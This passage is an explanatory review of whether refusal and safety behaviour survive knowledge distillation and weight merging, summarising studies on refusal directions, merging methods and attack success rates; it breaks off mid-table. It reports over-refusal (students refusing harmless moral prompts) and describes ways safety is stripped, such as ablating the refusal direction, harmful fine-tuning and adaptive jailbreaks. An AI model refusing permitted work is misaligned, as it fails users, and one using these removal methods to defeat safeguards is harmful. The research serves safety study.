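# Whether safety behaviour transfers through knowledge distillation and weight merging

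## What are distillation and weight merging, and how could they carry safety?

Knowledge distillation and weight merging are two ways to make a language model from existing ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that is cheaper to run. In weight merging, a developer combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one model by arithmetic, usually without further training. Merging can join, for instance, a model tuned for mathematics with one tuned for code, and the result takes no more compute to run than either.

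Developers have usually trained the source models in safety behaviour as well as skills. Safety behaviour means refusing harmful requests and, more broadly, acting on the values the developer wanted. Neither distillation nor weight merging handles safety separately, so any safety behaviour that transfers does so as part of whatever the procedure copies.

Distillation copies a language model's output probabilities, or text sampled from them, while weight merging copies its weights. The model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The weights are the stored numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Safety training changes both the weights and the probabilities, so either procedure could carry safety into a new model, but the two can fail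 for different reasons.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue ordinary text, and a model with no further training will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. Developers correct this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is its base model, and two fine-tuned models share a base if they started from the same weights. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual recipe, which has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals. The second is preference training, which can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model is rewarded for the kind of answer people prefer,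 or direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each update changes the weights slightly, making the opening words of a refusal more probable after a harmful request and the opening words of a helpful answer less probable.

Safety training can change a model's probabilities mostly in the first few tokens of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and to the pretrained model underneath it. The chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so safety training mostly had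 to teach it to begin one. The two models' token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training, because people rarely write example answers that start to help with a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces such answers during RLHF, so the reward doesn't shape them.

Safety training can now affect tokens later in a response than it did in 2024. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method. Its suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. This depth matters for distillation because a teacher's written refusal shows how it begins a response, but not what it would do halfway into a harmful answer.

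Refusal also has a recognisable trace inside the model. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations over harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones, and took the difference:

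$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Researchers computed a candidate refusal direction for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that worked best. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the component of the activations along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones (one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous). Researchers can use the refusal direction to look for safety behaviour in the activations of a student or merged model, as well as counting its refusals.

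In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Yet pushing a model along any of them increased its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off between the two, so in practice the directions work like a single control. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and can represent a request as harmful while still answering it. If that is right, a copy could inherit one without the other. A student model, for example, might still recognise harmful requests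 but no longer decline them.

### Distillation copies probabilities

The simplest kind of distillation uses only text. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains on the answers as if they were human examples. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the probabilities of teacher and student. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the cross-entropy

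$$L_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss is large when the student gave low probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the method works even when the teacher's weights are secret. Researchers call this off-policy distillation because the text comes from the teacher.

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can have the student match those instead. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

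$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)},$$

which is zero when the two agree. Matching minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, the forward KL, averaged over the positions of some fixed body of text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show that this amounts to cross-entropy against the teacher's whole distribution:

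$$-\sum_v p_T(v) \log p_S(v) = H(p_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S).$$

The entropy $H(p_T)$ does not depend on the student, so lowering the left side lowers the divergence by the same amount. Developers can combine this with ordinary training. For example, Budathoki and colleagues gave equal weight to forward KL and to cross-entropy on reference answers.

Full matching requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the developer usually needs the teacher's weights. It also assumes that both models split text into the same tokens. If they do not, the developer must first align the two sets of tokens. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing groups of tokens that cover the same stretch of text.

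When samples are limited, the teacher's probabilities add a good deal of information. A written refusal shows only that the teacher refused, while the probabilities also show how close it came to answering. With unlimited samples, the probabilities would add nothing, because sampled teacher text gives an unbiased estimate of the same objective, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains.

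Either way, the student trains on text it did not write, but has to continue its own text when it answers. An early mistake leaves it continuing text unlike its training data, which leads to more mistakes. In the worst case, according to Song and Zheng, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. In safety training, a careful teacher refuses harmful requests in its first words, so its transcripts contain hardly any answers that begin to help and then stop. The student therefore gets almost no practice in stopping partway through a harmful answer, a gap that Qi and colleagues also found in human examples.

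On-policy distillation lets the student do the writing. The student answers the prompt, the teacher scores that answer token by token, and the student shifts towards what the teacher would have preferred at each point. The common loss is the reverse KL on the student's own text:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

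Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's text and need not write any itself. The simplest version uses only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student chose, and the penalty at that position is $\log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)$. Comparing whole distributions requires the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position. In both versions, the developer must query the teacher during training and can't rely on a stored file of its answers, because the student's text may be text the teacher would never have produced.

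The source of the text and the direction of the KL are separate choices. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) first writes the on-policy loss with forward KL, then gives a general form that mixes student text with fixed text in any proportion and allows either direction. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that early distillation work mostly used forward KL, while recent work on language models increasingly favours reverse KL.

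Forward and reverse KL penalise different mistakes. Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher puts 98% on opening a refusal and 2% on opening an answer, while the student puts 50% on each. The forward KL is then about 0.60 and the reverse KL about 1.27 (in natural logarithms). Reverse KL weighs each token by the student's own probability, so it heavily penalises the 50% that the student puts on answering, where the teacher puts only 2%. *MiniLLM* (2023) describes this tendency as mode-seeking, meaning that the student concentrates on the teacher's main behaviours and ignores the minor ones.

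Having the teacher score the student's own text looks well suited to refusals, but if it scores only the tokens the student picked, a low score makes a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Song and Zheng point out that this gives little direct help to alternatives the student almost never produces. A student that almost never refuses may therefore need to train on some teacher-written text first. Thinking Machines Lab trained its mathematics students in that order, because training on teacher text makes a student more likely to produce tokens the teacher would also produce.

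A student that copies a teacher's probabilities may also pick up traits that no one can see in the text. Researchers use the term "subliminal learning" for cases where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it.

### Merging copies weights

Fine-tuning leaves a record in the weights, and subtraction isolates it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights,

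$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

and found that it behaves roughly like an ordinary vector. Adding it to the base installs the skill, scaling it changes the strength, and subtracting it takes the skill away. One of their experiments bears directly on conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, went only from 16.4 to 16.9. So a task vector can hold a disposition as well as a skill, and it makes sense to speak of a safety vector, the change that safety training made.

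Many models are fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights fixed. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has a low rank $r$. At rank 8, which Budathoki and colleagues used, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. The product $BA$ is the task vector for that matrix, so the same arithmetic applies. LoRA can learn less than full fine-tuning. On a mathematics benchmark, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA at rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale training on teacher text, and by 6% after on-policy distillation.

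Take $n$ fine-tuned models with weights $\theta_i$ and task vectors $\tau_i$. Linear averaging sets each weight of the merged model to the mean, $\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \theta_i$, or to a weighted mean. Task arithmetic adds up the changes instead:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \sum_i \tau_i,$$

where the developer tunes $\lambda$ on held-out data. With $\lambda = 1/n$ it is plain averaging again.

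SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, joins two models along an arc. Call the angle between their weight vectors $\phi$, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, set the blend. The formula, from a second survey by the same pair of researchers, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, then comes to

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_A \sin(\phi - \alpha\phi) + \theta_B \sin(\alpha\phi)}{\sin \phi}.$$

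The simple average of two vectors with the same length but different directions is shorter than either one. SLERP avoids this shrinkage, and developers mostly apply it layer by layer.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses interference between task vectors. The paper reports that fine-tuned models often change the same weight in opposite directions, even when there are only two models. It also found that many of the changes hardly matter, since keeping the largest 20% of a task vector's entries and setting the rest to zero gave comparable performance. The method has three steps.

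1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries and set the others to zero.
2. Elect signs: for each weight, add up the surviving entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average: for each weight, take the mean of the entries that have the elected sign and drop the others.

The result is scaled by $\lambda$ and added to the base model. Suppose, for example, that safety training lowered a weight by 0.6, while mathematics training raised it by 0.5 and coding training by 0.4. Averaging the three changes gives +0.1, a compromise that suits none of the three tasks well. TIES elects the positive sign because the two increases together are larger than the decrease. It then discards the safety change entirely and averages the other two, which gives +0.45.

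DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$, so that each entry keeps its expected value. At $p = 0.9$, it removes about nine in ten changes and multiplies the rest by ten. The developer then merges the thinned vectors using one of the other rules. DARE relies on fine-tuning changes being redundant. Researchers have mostly shown this redundancy on tests of skill, which don't establish whether the changes that produce refusals are as redundant.

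Merging reduces even a model's skill at ordinary tasks. On T5-base, a Google text model, Yadav and colleagues report an average score of 82.8 for the separate fine-tuned models, 65.9 for one model made by simple averaging and 73.9 for one made by TIES with tuned settings. A safety vector is subject to the same interference when merged, because it changes the same weights as the other fine-tuning.

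All these methods pair up weights by position, so the models normally need a shared base as well as the same architecture. Networks trained separately need not use the same position for the same job. If the hidden units in a layer are reordered and their connections are rearranged to match, the network still computes the same function. With $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units, there are $(n!)^L$ such orderings. Averaging two networks with unrelated orderings blends unrelated parts and typically ruins the result. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its ordering.

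They also tend to stay in one loss basin, a region of weight space where no model on the straight line between them has high loss. Song and Zheng show that the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most $\frac{K}{8}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$, where $K$ limits how sharply the loss curves. Models therefore average better when fine-tuning has moved them less far apart. But the bound applies to each loss separately, so a low loss on mathematics at the midpoint is not evidence about how the merged model handles refusals. Distillation doesn't require the two models to be close in weight space, and a student can differ from its teacher in size and architecture.

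### What a safety score measures

The standard measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. A lower rate is safer. Researchers send the model a fixed list of requests, and usually a second model judges the replies. Some researchers, including Qi and colleagues, use ASR only for tests under attack and otherwise report a harmfulness rate, but others use ASR for both.

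A model's attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the test. Budathoki and colleagues measured the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four public sets of harmful requests and found very different ASRs: 2.98% on AdvBench, 7.25% on JailbreakBench, 12.18% on HarmBench and 26.72% on SORRY-Bench. Comparing two models' ASRs is therefore useful only when both were measured on the same test with the same judge.

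A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In steering experiments by Joad and colleagues, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, which shows that a lower ASR can simply reflect a greater tendency to refuse. A damaged model can also look safe because it no longer writes coherently enough to do harm, so evaluations need ability tests as well.

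Even a model that does well on all three may not stay safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety. Shang and colleagues distilled two students, one off-policy and one on-policy, from a small teacher that had learned safety during pretraining. Averaged over four tests, the students' ASRs were nearly the same, at 0.31% and 0.16% respectively. After both were fine-tuned for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems, the off-policy student's ASR rose to 15.47% and the on-policy student's to 5.16%. The initial ASRs measured only how the students behaved with their existing weights, so they did not capture this large difference in how far the weights could change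 before safety weakened.

Testing a model on a fixed set of requests also doesn't show how it responds to attackers who adapt their prompts. Arditi and colleagues report that Llama-2 7B answered 0.0% of direct harmful requests, but 34.5% when attackers tailored a prompt to each one.

### Early or late

Whether safety behaviour survives distillation and merging affects when a developer should train for it. If it survives, the developer can train it once, in the teacher or the shared base, and every model made from that source benefits. If it does not, someone has to train for safety, or restore it, after the last distillation or merge for every new model. With open weights, that person may have no connection to the original developer and may simply have downloaded two models and averaged their weights.

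Training for safety early, during pretraining, can reduce a model's general ability. Shang and colleagues compared a safety-pretrained model with an ordinarily pretrained one after both had the same safety fine-tuning. Following the mathematics training, the safety-pretrained model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.80%, against 14.16% for the other. But it averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, against 48.00%. Late safety training avoids that loss and acts on the model that people will use, but the next person to fine-tune the model may undo it.

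## Does a student learn to refuse from its teacher's refusals?

The most direct way to pass on safety behaviour is to train the student on a careful teacher's answers to harmful requests. If the student has never learned to refuse, a few hundred examples can make a large difference. If it already has safety training, as most open chat models do, the results are much less reliable, and some students answer more harmful requests than before.

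### The early imitation models

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, hoping to get a similar assistant cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured how much of ChatGPT these imitations picked up. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that users had posted online. The models picked up ChatGPT's manner almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. But the models did not gain ChatGPT's knowledge, and on a test of factual questions the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

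Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its caution along with its style. The more imitation data a model had trained on, the less toxic its output became, because it learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers with a strong base model could copy this behaviour and avoid the cost of annotating their own data.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a student can learn to refuse from very few examples. They had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, mostly refusals, to 2,000 harmful prompts, and mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these into 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. LLaMA 7B fine-tuned without any of the safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers reviewed. With 500 to 1,000 safety examples, its answers were much less harmful and its scores on ability tests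 barely changed. With 2,000, it refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

The students in both studies started from pretrained models without safety training, so they had no refusals to lose.

### Refusals from o1-mini

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried the same approach on students that already refused. They wanted to fix a known weakness of chat models, which often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language they have seen less of. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection to OpenAI's o1-mini, then used LoRA to train three open chat models on its answers for two passes through the data. They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150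 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of them absent from the training data. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

The table gives each model's ASR in per cent, before and after distillation. The overall column also includes English.

| Model | Overall | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
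| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

All three students moved away from the teacher, and Gemma's ASR rose by 16.6 points. Repeat runs confirm the rises for Gemma (a mean of 19.7% over five runs) and Qwen (8.6%), but not for Llama. Only one of Llama's four runs, the one in the table, finished above the starting rate of 12.5%. The other three finished just under 12%, but their share of safe answers also fell, from 77.3% to about 71%, because the model gave more invalid ones. So Gemma and Qwen became less safe, while Llama became no safer and usually less coherent.

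ASR also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B-chat, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma-2's weights instead of a LoRA addition, its ASR was 19.8%, nearly as high as with LoRA.

Results varied by language. In the run shown above, Llama improved by two or three points in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Qwen's Swahili results show why the invalid category matters. Before distillation, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards it wrote the language somewhat better, and unsafe answers increased about as much as invalid ones fell, so part of its earlier safety in Swahili had come from being unable to write it.

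Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, which may compound one another, for why a careful teacher made its students less careful. They attribute the effect partly to the content of o1-mini's answers. A judge model classed only 57.2% of these as plain refusals. Another 33.1% were "boundary" answers, which are technically safe but engage closely with the harmful subject, and the remaining 9.7% fitted neither class. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, for example, o1-mini condemned the regime but also discussed motorways and employment. The Gemma student answered the same question by listing ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including anti-Semitism.

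The researchers also suggest that distillation magnified the teacher's lapses, since o1-mini itself answered 3.1% of the harmful prompts. Their other possible explanation is catastrophic forgetting, where training on a narrow task overwrites what a model knew before. As evidence, they cite drops in accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen.

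They tested the boundary explanation by training new students on the plain refusals alone. Llama's ASR fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before any distillation. Gemma's fell to 12.0%, still more than double its starting rate. Mathematics scores did not recover, with Llama at 61.5%, Qwen at 55.3% and Gemma at 87.7%.

This is fairly good evidence that the boundary answers did harm, although the set of plain refusals is also much smaller, and less training could explain some of the improvement. The result also weakens the case for forgetting as the main cause. Llama's mathematical ability fell just as much in the version that halved its ASR, so a drop in mathematics is a poor guide to a drop in safety. The experiment does not separately test whether the student magnifies the teacher's lapses.

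Gemma's remaining rise must have another cause. Fine-tuning itself is plausible, since Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation on harmless tasks alone can erode a student's refusals. Training a student for as long on unrelated text would have helped settle this. The tests also covered only harmful prompts and mathematics, so they would have missed any over-refusal that the plain refusals caused.

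Training on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its text, may not help either. Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent anonymous study in which this damaged safety more than training on the text did. They could not test this themselves because OpenAI does not expose o1-mini's probabilities.

### Uniform refusals are easy to copy

Plain refusals may work better partly because they are so similar to one another. *R1dacted* (2025) tests this more cleanly, using politically sensitive questions instead of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, skips its usual reasoning on many questions about subjects such as Taiwan and gives a stock answer favourable to China, or sometimes refuses outright. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples that others had used for distillation, mixed with a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan.

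With ten stock answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced each of the ten stock answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%. Scores on three reasoning tests barely fell. But the censorship spread to other political subjects, and the student more often answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first.

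So a student can learn to refuse from a handful of visible refusals. However, this test was much easier than MultiJail because the new questions came from the same collection as the training examples, on the same subject and in the same language.

DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that a student picks up little of its teacher's censorship when the training data contain few such examples. The company trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1. On 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, each of the six censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. These low rates may depend on how the models are questioned. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) used an automated crawler to search for refused topics and found that DeepSeek-R1-70B refused some that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party.

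### Copying the reasoning as well

A written refusal shows the teacher's decision but not the reasoning that led to it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their students therefore learned surface features of o1-mini's refusals without the underlying principles. An obvious remedy is to train the student on the teacher's reasoning too.

In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, the developer gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant written safety policy, and asks it to think through what the policy requires before it answers. A reward model filters out bad results. The developer then removes the policy and trains the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so the student has to learn to recall and apply rules that are no longer in the prompt.

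Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, ran this procedure with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. The students were all instruction-tuned models, trained with LoRA on prompts from a set of 41,000. Most became safer. The researchers also tested two of the students against PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Attack success fell from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and from 68% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

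The choice of teacher mattered a great deal, but the results followed no obvious order. The next table shows ASR (%) on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, for five of the students and four of the teachers. The three teachers whose names begin with R1 are themselves students of DeepSeek-R1.

| Student | Before | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
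| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but this did not carry over to their students. The small Llama went from 18.7% to 47.3% with the 70-billion-parameter teacher, but fell to 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Four of these five students became less safe when trained with QwQ-32B. Sharing a pretrained model didn't guarantee a good match either. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student did better with the Llama-based 8B teacher than with R1-Qwen-14B (15.4%), which started from the same model as the student. Pathmanathan and Huang call this mismatch an alignment gap. They found that it persisted after a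 further round of reinforcement learning, but don't identify what makes a teacher suit a student.

Small teachers often did surprisingly well on safety, but they made the student less capable. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.2% on GSM8K with R1-Qwen-1.5B as its teacher, compared with 87.1% with R1-Qwen-32B.

The same student could also give both kinds of answer to one prompt. When Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had at first succeeded got a safe answer more than half the time. They then asked where the unsafe answers came from. For each answer of $L$ tokens, they compared the distilled student's probabilities $p_S$ with those of the same student before distillation, $p_0$:

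$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big).$$

This average was lower for unsafe answers, meaning that the student still behaved much like its base model on them. The difference between safe and unsafe answers was clearer in the models' internal activations. The activations of the distilled student and its base were more alike at the last token of an unsafe answer than of a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the base model, and that the new reasoning was added without fully replacing it.

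They turned this into a filter. The student writes eight answers, and the developer keeps the one whose activations are least like the base model's. This cut ASR by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, compared with generating a single answer. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The filter did almost nothing on ordinary instruction-tuned models and their pretrained bases, so the effect seems specific to students that have learned to reason about safety.

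The harmful content plausibly comes from the base model, but the measurements don't quite establish that. Distillation pushed the students towards long, policy-citing refusals, so any other kind of answer will look more like the base model's than those refusals do. The similarity could therefore reflect how strongly distillation affected a particular answer, rather than where its harmful content came from. Either way, it makes sense for developers to test their particular pairing of teacher and student and to sample more than one answer per prompt.

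### From refusals to values

A student can copy its teacher's wording without acting on the teacher's values. When one of Pathmanathan and Huang's student models was asked, in a science-fiction setting, how to make a virus deadlier, it refused in one sample, citing safety policy. In another, it deliberated in a similar way but checked the request against the wrong policy, the one on harassment and hate speech. It found no hate speech and decided to help.

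Bianchi and colleagues saw a simpler version of this in 2023. Their models rejected a hateful claim when asked whether they agreed with it, even the model trained without safety examples, but could still write an argument for the same claim when told to. Students trained on refusals of harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") also complied with harmful instructions more often than students trained on refusals of requests phrased as instructions.

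To tell copying from a wider change in values, researchers must test the student on questions that its training data did not cover. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using the opinions of political, religious and education groups. They collected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained three pretrained models on reworded versions of some of these questions, varying the share of answers from each group, and held back the rest for testing. The answers came from surveys rather than a teacher model, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation, although a student trained on a teacher's stated opinions would get a similar signal.

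On questions covered in training, the models agreed with the better-represented group more often than its share of the examples would suggest. On held-back questions they leaned the same way but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Memorising answers would not have shifted the models on new questions, so they do seem to have learned some general leaning. If a teacher's opinions work the same way, a student could end up more partisan than its teacher on familiar questions and less partisan on new ones.

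A developer who finds such a leaning can't count on every kind of further training to remove it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed the leaning, but direct preference optimisation on the same data left most of it. Removing answers on contested subjects from the training data may not be enough to prevent it either. Liu and colleagues found that students also picked up opinions from tasks without any opinion questions, and *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a teacher's readiness to accept or avoid harm can pass to a student through correct answers to science problems.

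There is little evidence on moral judgement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The students refused 32.00% of harmless moral prompts, against 0.52% for the instruction-tuned models, and gave stereotyped answers to 10.50% of benign prompts, against 4.91%. The difference in toxicity was smaller, at 20.28% against 17.72%. A student that refuses a third of harmless moral questions has probably lost some ability to tell them from harmful ones. But without the teacher's scores, we can't tell whether the students inherited this fault from the teacher or acquired it in training.

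There is even less evidence on whether a student learns written principles, such as a constitution that a developer writes for its model. Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment comes closest, because its teacher reasoned from written policies that the student never saw. But its safety tests used harmful requests broadly like those in the training data, so a student could refuse them by recognising a familiar kind of request. A harder test would choose one kind of case to which the principles plainly apply, exclude it entirely from the training data, and compare how the student and the teacher respond to it.

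## What happens to a student's safety when the teacher's answers are all harmless?

Most developers who distil a model want to transfer a skill, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems, and have no reason to ask the teacher anything harmful. The teacher's answers therefore contain almost no refusals. In most experiments so far, students that already had safety training answered more harmful requests after learning from such answers, even though nothing in the data contradicted their safety training. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model, the kind of data and even the formatting of the prompts.

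The loss function helps explain why. Budathoki and colleagues, who ran the most detailed study of this case, minimised

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ holds only harmless prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$. On a harmless prompt, teacher and student both give almost no probability to refusing, so the teacher's probabilities carry very little information about when to refuse. Nothing in the loss penalises the student for changing how it responds to harmful prompts. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can change the other as a side effect. (This is separate from subliminal learning.)

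### Three students and one harmless dataset

Budathoki and colleagues paired a larger teacher with a smaller student from each of three model families: Llama (8 and 3 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 2 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 3 billion). The students were all instruction-tuned and already refused many harmful requests. The researchers used LoRA to distil each teacher into its student on about 11,400 examples from Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions with human-written answers. They also fine-tuned the same students on the same answers without a teacher, so comparing the two runs shows what the teacher's probabilities added.

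They ran each version with two prompt templates. A chat template wraps every message in special markers that show where the user's and model's turns begin and end. The plain template had only the headings "Instruction" and "Response". The main tests all used the chat template, as deployed assistants do.

The table gives ASR in per cent on the two broader tests.

| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat |
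|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
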